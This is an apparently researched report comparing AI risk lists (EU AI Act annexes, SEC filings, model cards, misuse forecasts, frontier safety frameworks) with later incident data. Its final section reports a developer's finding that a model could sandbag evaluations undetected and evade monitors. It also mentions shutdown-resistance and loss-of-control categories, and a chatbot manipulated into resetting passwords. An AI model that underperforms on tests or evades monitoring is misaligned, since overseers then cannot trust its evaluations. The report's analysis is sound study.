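
The amendments also don't show how much harm the list covered. Lawmakers respond to scandals, and a harm that builds up slowly or that victims don't notice may never cause one. For example, a biased hiring program can reject thousands of applicants who never learn why. The Commission listed hiring programs from the start, but the harm would have been just as hard to notice if it had left them off.

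A fairer test would be whether the EU acts on warnings before serious harm occurs. One such warning came during the consultations for the first review, when a member state suggested banning AI intended to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The European Commission answered that existing cybersecurity laws seemed to cover the risk, and marked the idea for further monitoring.

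## AI incidents sorted by the EU's risk categories

The changes to the AI Act show which harms lawmakers noticed, but not what share of reported harm their lists covered. You can estimate that share by sorting the incidents in an AI incident database into the Act's categories. The European Commission did this for its first review of the lists, and two groups of researchers have done it with other collections. High-risk systems seem to account for a minority of reported incidents, possibly no more than their share of all AI systems. That would be a poor result for the list, but incident databases miss many of the harms lawmakers had in mind when they wrote it.

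### The European Commission's count

The European Commission took its incidents from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database that the OECD compiles from the news. The Commission sorted all 3,791 incidents reported from January 2024 to May 2025, but it published rough shares instead of exact figures because the database gives only brief summaries.

| Where the Commission put the incidents | Share | Examples |
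|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Copyright disputes, privacy violations, military AI |
| Products in Annex I | About 10% | Medical devices, self-driving cars |
| Banned practices, and similar ones it considered for a ban | About 20% | Emotion recognition at work, sexual deepfakes, scams |
| Areas in Annex III | About 10% | Police face recognition, software that screens CVs |
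| Transparency rules, or risks that had not yet caused harm | The rest, roughly 10% | Unlabelled deepfakes |

The Commission found that a "substantial portion" of the incidents in Annex III's eight areas involved a listed use, such as an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefits for fraud and led to needless investigations. But a "considerable number" didn't clearly match any listed use. The Commission judged that a few others involved uses less risky than the listed ones, such as cameras that detect traffic offences.

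The uses listed in Annex III therefore account for less than 10% of the incidents. Adding the products in Annex I brings the high-risk category's share to between 10% and 20%. Excluding incidents that the Act doesn't address raises that share to between 20% and 40%. The second range is fairer, because lawmakers never meant the high-risk list to deal with copyright or military AI.

All these shares depend on what the database counts as one incident. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a program groups news articles about the same event, and language models decide whether the event is an incident. The program adds new articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to show up as a separate incident, so a story that stays in the news for months can be counted many times. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for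 US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, partway through the Commission's period. Until then it had used older machine-learning techniques to pick out incidents, and it has been relabelling those earlier incidents since.

### The gaps the Commission found

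In the incidents, the Commission identified three kinds of harm that its lists might not cover. The clearest was sexual deepfakes, which the EU has since banned. The review was due in August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*), but the Commission published it nine months late. The incidents it covers end in May 2025, more than six months before the Grok scandal. The database therefore already contained evidence of this gap, and the Commission could have pointed it out before the scandal if it had published the review on time.

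The second gap was scams. The Act's existing bans on manipulation may cover AI intended for fraud, but only if the financial harm is significant and there is a plausible causal link to the AI system. The bans might not cover someone who uses a cloned voice to take small sums from many people.

The third was political disinformation, which accounted for a "significant number" of incidents. Annex III lists AI intended to influence elections, but these campaigns mostly used deepfake videos and images, which people can make with a general-purpose image generator not intended for elections. The Commission said it would clarify in guidelines whether some of these systems count as high-risk. If they do, the list will cover more of the incidents, even though neither the list nor the harm will have changed.

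In all three cases, people use AI to harm other people, a kind of harm that the 2021 list left out. The incidents suggest that this omission was the list's main weakness.

The Commission did not flag companion and self-help chatbots as a gap in its analysis of incidents, although they came up in its consultations. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, objects that therapy chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe and still fall outside the high-risk rules. The Commission notes an exception for chatbots that recognise emotions. A regulator who relied only on incident counts could have missed this gap.

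### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker currently classifies 26% of incidents as high-risk and another 5% as involving prohibited AI. According to the Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports that experts and members of the public submit. A language model reads the reports on each incident, assigns it to one of the EU AI Act's four tiers and writes a short justification (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*).

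An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, put 35% of incidents in the high-risk category and 3% in the prohibited category. Part of the change may reflect a real shift in the mix of incidents. According to the Initiative's *Timeline*, incidents involving image, voice and video generators have risen sharply since 2022 and now make up about half of the total. Most of these generators are not high-risk under the Act, so they lower the high-risk share.

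But new incidents probably can't explain the whole drop. The earlier version attributed 426 incidents, or 35%, to malicious actors, which implies a total of about 1,200. It must therefore have had about 425 high-risk incidents. The later version has almost 400 more incidents overall, but only about 415 high-risk ones (26% of 1,600). Some of the new incidents almost certainly involved high-risk systems, so the language model, or a change in its instructions, probably moved some of the older ones to other tiers.

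The tracker's developers know that this label is unreliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The experts agreed only moderately on the EU tier, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four of the eight models agreed with the experts' final answers less often than chance would predict. Clearer instructions brought the best model up to the human level, but the developers had worked out those instructions on the same ten incidents.

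Of the models' errors, 57% were too low and 43% too high, so the overall shares may be more accurate than the individual labels. However, ten incidents are too few to be confident of that.

Language models classify systems more accurately when the descriptions are clear. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a model sorted written scenarios that stated each system's intended use. For the high-risk scenarios, it scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and coverage. News reports usually explain what went wrong but seldom state the provider's intended purpose, which the EU's categories depend on.

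### Why the two counts differ

MIT's 26% is higher than the Commission's range for all incidents (10% to 20%) but within its range for incidents that the Act addresses (20% to 40%). The Commission first asked whether the Act was the right law for each incident and set aside almost half of them. MIT's language model has to assign a tier to every incident, including copyright disputes.

The figures for prohibited AI are further apart, at about 20% for the Commission and 5% for MIT, but they aren't directly comparable. MIT counts only practices that the Act bans, while the Commission also counts practices that it was considering for a ban, such as making sexual deepfakes.

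The two databases also cover different years and collect reports differently. The OECD's software searches the news every day, while the AI Incident Database depends largely on what its contributors happen to read. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of that database's 5,866 submissions.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a third, far larger collection, with 54,386 incidents from about 265,000 news reports. About two-thirds of the reports come from Chinese news, which helps balance the English-language databases. The paper charts the distribution across the EU's tiers but doesn't give the shares in the text. Exact figures wouldn't help much anyway, because the model that labelled the incidents chose the right tier for only 54% of those in a test.

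The mix of incidents depends on the source. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for about 12% of incidents in RiskNet, compared with 27% in the earlier MIT version. Some of that difference may come from labelling, but a list that omits scams will look less accurate when tested against a database with more of them.

### Comparison with the AI systems in use

Whether a high-risk share of 26% is a good score depends on what share of AI systems are high-risk. The best available baseline is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which covers 641 systems, 535 of them from *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023). Almost 3 in 10 were high-risk, and for about 1 in 10 the category was unclear.

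If high-risk systems make up 29% of all systems and 26% of incidents, they are no more likely to appear in an incident than other systems. Annex III alone covered 75 of the 641 systems (12%) and at most 10% of the Commission's incidents, or 20% of those that the Act addresses. The incident rate for Annex III systems was therefore at most 0.8 times that of other systems by the first measure and 1.9 times by the second. By contrast, the FDA's high-risk medical devices had serious recalls at about 7 times the rate of other devices.

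The relative rate changes with the estimate of the share of AI systems that are high-risk, which is its denominator. Voss (2022), in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, notes that the Commission, in its impact assessment, expected only 10% of AI systems to be high-risk. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) put 18% in the high-risk group, 42% in the low-risk group and the remaining 40% in neither. The table shows the relative rate for each estimate, using the current and earlier MIT shares.

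| Share of AI systems that are high-risk | Relative rate if 26% of incidents are high-risk | Relative rate if 35% are |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Commission's assumption) | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 18% (appliedAI) | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 29% (appliedAI Institute for Europe) | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The 10% figure is the least convincing because the Commission assumed it before anyone had classified a large set of real systems. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which classified more than 2,400 uses of AI at 628 German start-ups, also concluded that the Act's impact was "broader than often assumed". The relative rate therefore seems most likely to be between about 1 and 2.5, which would make high-risk systems at most modestly over-represented among reported incidents.

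This comparison is only suggestive. The 641 systems come from companies, mostly in Germany, while many of the uses listed in Annex III are by police forces, border agencies and benefits offices. The researchers also classified the systems before legislators added an exemption for some listed uses, so fewer of the systems may count as high-risk under the final Act.

A bigger problem is that the denominator counts systems rather than how much people use them. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues, but it counts as one system, and so does a program used by a single factory. General-purpose chatbots and image generators probably account for a much larger share of AI use than of AI systems. If so, high-risk systems account for a smaller share of use than their share of systems in the table, and their rate of harm per use could be much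 higher than other systems'.

### Harms that never reach a database

The best defence of the EU's list is that databases built on news reports easily capture a fake video of a politician but capture a wrongly refused loan late or never. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the incident has to fit the database's definition.

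Differences at each step compound. Suppose a fake video has an 80% chance of passing each step and a wrongful refusal has a 50% chance. About 26% of the videos would end up in the database, but fewer than 2% of the refusals would. If all high-risk incidents were likewise 17 times less likely than the rest to be recorded, MIT's 26% high-risk share would correspond to a true share of about 85%.

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring program, in a country where people don't speak English, that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the program without anyone identifying the pattern. Credit scoring has been on the EU's list since 2021, so this harm would fall within a listed category but be absent from the databases.

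*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found malicious use in 198 of 499 incidents involving generative AI. It cautions that the press may over-report deepfakes because they are sensational and easy to understand. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

But detection bias doesn't always inflate the share of incidents from unlisted systems. Some high-risk systems, such as self-driving cars, are very visible, and their crashes attract regulators and reporters. Other harms, which the list leaves out, are well hidden. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries. The estimate is rough, because it applies OpenAI's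 figures to every chatbot, but even if it were a hundred times too high, nearly all such conversations would be missing from the database.

Sexual deepfakes are probably under-counted too. They are now so common that Mengesha and colleagues recommend measuring them with surveys instead of incident reports. Correcting for detection bias would certainly add many wrongful decisions to the record, but it would also add a great deal of harm from chatbots and deepfakes, and nobody knows which increase would be larger.

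### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Wrongful automated decisions can take years to come to light. In the Netherlands, algorithms played a central role in flagging parents as possible benefit cheats, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of people, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The tax authority introduced a risk-scoring model in 2013, but the government didn't resign over the scandal until January 2021. A count of AI incidents in the model's first few years would probably have missed the harm.

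Annex III lists deciding who gets benefits as a high-risk use, so the case supports the claim that listed systems cause serious harm that databases record late. It also shows that incident counts are a poor measure of severity. The scandal harmed thousands of families, but a database would normally record it as one incident, the same as a single fake video. The list would score much better if researchers counted victims of wrongful accusations instead of events, though counting victims would also give more weight to scams and sexual deepfakes.

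However, the case can't count as a successful prediction, because the Commission already knew about the scandal when it published its draft list in April 2021, three months after the Dutch government fell.

Large scandals of this kind eventually reach the databases. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) searched the AI Incident Database for harm in education and employment and found several unfair decision systems, including MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Smaller cases are more likely to stay hidden, because outsiders often don't know that an authority uses an algorithm.

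The Dutch government set up a public register of algorithms after the scandal. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that 70 government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they hadn't weighed the risks against the opportunities.

The auditors also found that government organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. If an organisation wrongly does so and the system then harms someone, a researcher who relies on the organisation's label will count the harm as one the legal list missed, even though the list covered the system.

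### Rules that had not taken effect

The rules can't have prevented much of the harm that the list predicted, because the Annex III duties haven't started to apply. Many of the incidents also happened outside the EU, where the Act often doesn't apply. The bans took effect in February 2025, so they covered only the last four months of the Commission's 17-month period, and authorities couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

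Once the high-risk rules apply, the duty to report serious incidents may make harms from listed applications more likely to be detected, which would make the list look more accurate than it is. The reports may not help researchers, because the Act doesn't require authorities to publish them, and Mengesha and colleagues note that its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

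## Companies' and experts' lists of AI risks compared with later incidents

Companies and independent experts both anticipated many of the AI harms that later occurred. Companies know their own products better than EU lawmakers, who knew most AI systems only from the outside. Experts can name any danger, whereas the lawmakers had to fit AI into legal categories. But companies mostly warned of risks to themselves, and experts were better at naming harms than at predicting when they would occur or who would cause them.

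### Warnings to investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), such as Alphabet and Tesla, must tell investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. These warnings are useful for testing companies' foresight because they are public, dated and compulsory, and a company can be liable for misleading ones.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, false information and security flaws. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether the company that supplied or used the AI had already named that type of risk, and whether it named it in its next filing.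 Most of the other incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI and TikTok, for example, do not.

| | Named the risk type before the incident | Did not name it before |
|---|---|---|
| Named it afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did not name it afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In half of the incidents, the company never named the risk type. Company warnings predicted the risk type in 45% of incidents (852 of 1,901).

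How often companies named a risk depended heavily on the kind of harm. They named the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for only 2% of "social system harms", which damage public information, democracy or the distribution of power. Both figures include risks that a company first named after the incident. The figures for risks named before the incident were 62% and 1%.

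In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, which matched a type of risk that its parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet did not name this type of risk before or after the incident.

The matching is lenient but mostly sound. Two language models checked 94 incidents that had been matched to company warnings, and each confirmed that the warning described the harm in 89 cases. With seven broad types of risk instead of 24, companies still missed 42% of incidents, but the share of social system harms they missed fell from 98% to 58%. This was partly because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about damage to public information. The narrower types seem fairer, since a wrong answer to one user is a very different harm from the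 loss of independent news.

A company that names many risks will match some incidents by chance. To measure this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year, 1,000 times. Actual coverage was 62% for system failures, compared with 54% after shuffling, and 1% for social system harms, compared with 29%. Chance therefore can't explain why companies left out social harms. The result for system failures is harder to interpret, because shuffling changes little at a company whose incidents are nearly all of one type.

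You would expect this pattern from a list written for investors. A crash can lead to lawsuits and recalls, which cost the company money. Disinformation harms the public, so there is rarely one person who can sue. Companies also missed 42% of incidents of fraud and manipulation, such as deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. In these cases the victims lose the money, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

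Amazon had named the type of risk involved before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72, possibly because one AI failure hardly affects the value of such a large company. When a company gave no warning, its managers may still have expected the harm but decided that investors wouldn't care.

The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Longer lists probably explain more of this drop than better foresight does. The share of companies naming any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of companies' first mentions of a type of risk followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. The study can't show whether precision fell as the lists grew, because it starts from incidents and doesn't count warnings that no incident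 followed.

### Developers' notes on their own models

Many developers describe their models in "model cards", documents that explain what a model does and where it may fail. They have less reason than company lawyers to think about investors when writing them. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had not filled in the standard template.

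The remaining cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks. Rao's team compared these mentions with 967 risks that researchers had described in published frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Type of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
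| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and about technical failures and limits (37%, compared with 24%). They said little about malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. The risks researchers mentioned matched the incidents more closely, but researchers also gave malicious use less attention than its share of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that both groups overlook such harms because the harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

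These percentages show how much developers emphasized each risk, rather than whether they mentioned it at all. Developers named malicious use, so a test that only checked for a mention would count it as foreseen. The percentages also reflect a lot of copying, since 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others. Most of the models on Hugging Face process language, while the incidents involve every kind of AI, including warehouse robots. The developer of a translation model would have little reason to list risks from robots.

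Rao's team calls researchers' heavy emphasis on social and economic harm forward-looking, though it could also be a false alarm. Incident databases can't settle the matter because they tend to miss slow harms. The neglect of fraud is better established, because even a database that misses many scams contains a large number of them. The people closest to the technology overlooked fraud much as the EU's lawmakers did.

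### Three forecasts of misuse

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described 19 ways people might use AI in attacks, with technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Eight were digital, such as automated hacking; five were physical, such as attacks by swarms of drones; and six were political, such as fake videos of state leaders. Brundage and colleagues cautioned that these were illustrations, not definitive forecasts, and that some might never happen.

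In February 2019, a University College London centre that studies future crime helped bring together 31 people from universities, business, police and government. Over two days, they ranked about 20 AI-enabled crimes by harm, profit to the criminal, feasibility and how hard each would be to stop. They looked up to 15 years ahead, to 2034. They ranked audio and video impersonation highest. The top group also included tailored phishing, AI-written fake news, large-scale blackmail, attacks on AI-controlled systems and the use of driverless vehicles as weapons.

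That same month, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing.

Many later cases come from OpenAI's reports on users it has banned, including *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarises more cases, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes a program called AkiraBot.

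| Forecast harm | Who forecast it | Later case | Reported by | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams tailored to the victim | 2018 report, workshop | Scammers approached American men in their 40s by replying to their posts about golf | OpenAI | Good |
| Impersonation | All three | ChatGPT users posed as law firms and US officials | Insurance Journal | Good |
| Fake videos of politicians | 2018 report, workshop | A fake video showed a US congressman endorsing military support for a Taiwanese party | Rao and colleagues | Good |
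| Mass spam | OpenAI | AkiraBot sent unique messages to 80,000 websites | OODA Loop | Later than feared, different actor |
| Automated influence campaigns | 2018 report | A probably Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for making videos | OpenAI | Partial: AI helped make the content, not choose whom to influence |
| Automated hacking | 2018 report, workshop | Chinese-language accounts got help with phishing and malware | OpenAI | Partial: AI assisted people |
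| Attacks on AI systems | 2018 report, workshop | Hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to reset Instagram passwords in 2026 | *Whose Risks Count?* | Right target, different method |
| Terror attacks with driverless cars or robots | 2018 report, workshop | No comparable record | – | None so far |

The digital and political forecasts did much better than the physical ones. In Rao's data, fraud (15%) and disinformation or surveillance (7%) account for almost all the incidents of malicious use (22%), leaving very few involving cyberattacks or weapons. This scarcity is only weak evidence against the forecasts of hacking, since a hacker's use of AI is much easier to miss than a terrorist attack and may never become public.

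Forecasts that named the right harm often got its timing wrong. The five-year period in the 2018 report ended in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, and most of the cases in the table came later. GPT-2 is the clearest example. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model, nine months after withholding it. Its partners had shown that GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda, but people who wanted propaganda or spam didn't seem to be using it.

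OpenAI's caution may have prevented some misuse of GPT-2, but it probably wasn't the main reason so little appeared, because other developers had already released larger models by then. GPT-2 was also unreliable. Only about half of its samples were reasonable even on familiar topics, and OpenAI expected more misuse once the output became more dependable. AkiraBot later used GPT-4o mini, a much more capable OpenAI model, to promote dubious search-optimisation services, and went unnoticed for four months.

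The digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI in 2019 for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Later events support OpenAI's concern about what models like GPT-2 could do, but they don't show that GPT-2 itself was dangerous enough to withhold.

OpenAI also misjudged which misuses would be most common. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found advertisements for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies, which had featured much less in its risk assessments. It had included spam on its 2019 list, so its mistake was partly that it ranked spam too low.

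OpenAI limited the length of text that GPT-3 could produce because it feared long, misleading articles. A pilot study found that such limits had little effect on violations, and the company came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

None of the three forecasts listed fake sexual images of ordinary people as a separate danger, although the EU later banned software that makes them. OpenAI's omission is understandable because GPT-2 only wrote text. The workshop considered fake video for blackmail and impersonation, but it put AI-assisted stalking and partner abuse in its lowest-ranked group because such crimes target one person at a time and seemed hard to scale up. Sexual deepfakes also target one person at a time, but an easy-to-use image generator lets large numbers of people make them.

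All three forecasts were about deliberate misuse, so it would be unfair to count accidents, biased decisions or chatbots that encourage self-harm as misses.

### Forecasts with probabilities

A forecast with a probability and a deadline is easier to score. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term dangers to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, on subjects including AI benchmarks, bioweapons and renewable energy.

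Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On AI, experts seem to have done better, though not well. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the AI advances that later occurred, while superforecasters gave 9.7%.

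Looking only at advances that occurred makes forecasters seem less accurate than they were, because it ignores the advances they correctly doubted. Still, AI abilities clearly arrived sooner than most of them expected, whereas the misuse of GPT-2 came later than OpenAI feared. Both errors can occur together because, even after a model can do something harmful, criminals still have to find it cheaper or more reliable than their existing methods.

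The questions answered so far can't settle who is right about the largest dangers. Participants in the tournament also gave probabilities of human extinction, and someone who is good at predicting benchmark scores over three years may not be good at predicting extinction.

### Vague warnings and long lists

Many of the successful warnings in company filings were so vague that almost any incident would have matched them. Microsoft told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which counted as advance notice when its Bing chatbot made things up. In the sample of 94 incidents, one of the two language models found a specific warning for 46 and only a general one for 43. If only specific warnings counted, and the same proportions held for all the incidents that companies seemed to have foreseen, coverage would fall from 45% to about 22%.

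Model cards also describe risks too vaguely to check against later incidents. Developers warned that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion". One developer wrote that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to anything from harmless entertainment to fraud. OpenAI's list of misuses for GPT-2 included "other applications we can't yet anticipate", an honest caveat that no event could prove wrong.

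A long list can be just as hard to refute. By the time of the disclosure study, the MIT AI Risk Repository had 1,725 entries collected from 74 published frameworks, so almost any incident will resemble one of them. Such a catalogue is useful for checking for overlooked risks, but a regulator can't use it to decide what to deal with first unless someone ranks the entries.

The crime workshop avoided this problem by making participants rank the crimes. They placed each one on a grid of 16 squares with only one square at each end, so they couldn't call everything extremely harmful. A ranking like this can be wrong, and so far this one has been wrong to place driverless vehicles near the top. But it also placed impersonation above burglar robots, which gave police a reason to prepare for impersonation first.

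Rao and colleagues recommend that every description of a risk at least give the situation in which harm might occur. That would rule out most of the vague warnings, but a description can also be too detailed to match any real incident. For example, Brundage and colleagues illustrated one danger with a story about a cleaning robot that slips into a German ministry and kills the finance minister with a hidden bomb. That exact attack never happened, but few people would say this refutes the idea of a robot bomb.

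Tesla specifically warned investors in 2021 that it expected further accidents involving its vehicles to cause death or injury. It had named the risk type in advance for 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% at Alphabet. But such accidents had already happened, which made them easier to predict than a new kind of harm.

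## Lists of dangerous AI capabilities compared with events so far

Tesla could warn investors about fatal crashes because its cars had already had some. The largest AI developers also list dangers that nobody has yet seen, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. By December 2026 models had reached several of the listed capabilities, in one case at the highest level, but none is known to have caused a disaster on the scale the developers had in mind. The harm that did occur was smaller, and much of it came from behaviour that developers had left off their lists or marked only for research.

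### From capability to safeguard

With a capability list, the developer usually writes the list, tests its own models against it and decides what follows. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps, which for biology work like this:

1. OpenAI names the capability and describes how it could lead to "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
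2. It sets two thresholds. A model reaches High if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known ones, or could make a biological threat without human help.
3. It runs automated tests on each major new model. If the results are worrying or unclear, experts may carry out slower studies, including laboratory work.
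4. It attaches safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out the most an attacker could get out of it. A group of OpenAI leaders then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards, which top management can accept or reject. Other developers' policies have much in common with OpenAI's, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

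OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", meaning that they reliably show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A test could do this perfectly even if models above the threshold never hurt anyone.

The tests are also reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. In 2025 OpenAI named "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance in tests, as a subject for research. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. This makes a low test score less reassuring, although it is evidence only of what Astra can do under pressure, not of what it normally does.

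### Four lists and their dates

Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, dates from July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025).

| Capability or risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code |
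|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | December 2023 | October 2024 | May 2024, at first only biology | July 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | December 2023; research only since April 2025 | October 2024 | By April 2026 | July 2025 |
| Cyberattacks | December 2023 | October 2024, for investigation only | May 2024 | July 2025 |
| AI research | December 2023, within "model autonomy"; separate since April 2025 | October 2024 | May 2024 | Not separate |
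| Persuasion or manipulation | December 2023 to April 2025 | Not listed in October 2024 | September 2025 | July 2025 |
| Loss of control | December 2023, within "model autonomy"; research only since April 2025 | September 2023, as autonomy | May 2024, as autonomy; deceptive models added February 2025 | July 2025 |

The dates for Anthropic are October 2024 because that version of its policy was the first to set separate thresholds for weapons and AI research. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), but it rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, opens with recommendations for the whole industry and then sets out a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

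OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm. The harm must be severe by OpenAI's definition, "net new" (nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A capability that doesn't meet all five can become a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons into this group partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

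The EU code comes closest to having a catch-all clause. Developers must always assess four named risks: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) cites harm to democratic processes as an example.

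### Persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. It judged that persuasion didn't meet the five criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It promised to handle them through its usage rules and by investigating influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision that mass manipulation was no longer a critical risk.

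Within six months, the EU and Google DeepMind had both added manipulation to their lists. Google DeepMind's category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026, but on a second list, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations under California law and the EU code. The new framework has no risk tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still has chapters on only three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and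 AI self-improvement.

The companies disagree about whether testing for manipulation before release is useful. Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed new manipulation tests. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release works better for much of the problem, because an influence operation depends on what people do with a model. The operations OpenAI has uncovered fit that view, since they mostly used AI to produce ordinary posts and videos and did not need an unusually persuasive model.

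But OpenAI's measure of severe harm can't show whether dropping the category was a mistake. It counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A campaign that swung a national election might cause no deaths or grave injuries, and any financial losses might be hard to measure.

### Cyberattacks

Developers' predictions have been most accurate for hacking. OpenAI listed it in 2023, when models were far less capable, and first treated a model as High in this category in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It had also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected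 browser and operating system and shown that it could exploit them.

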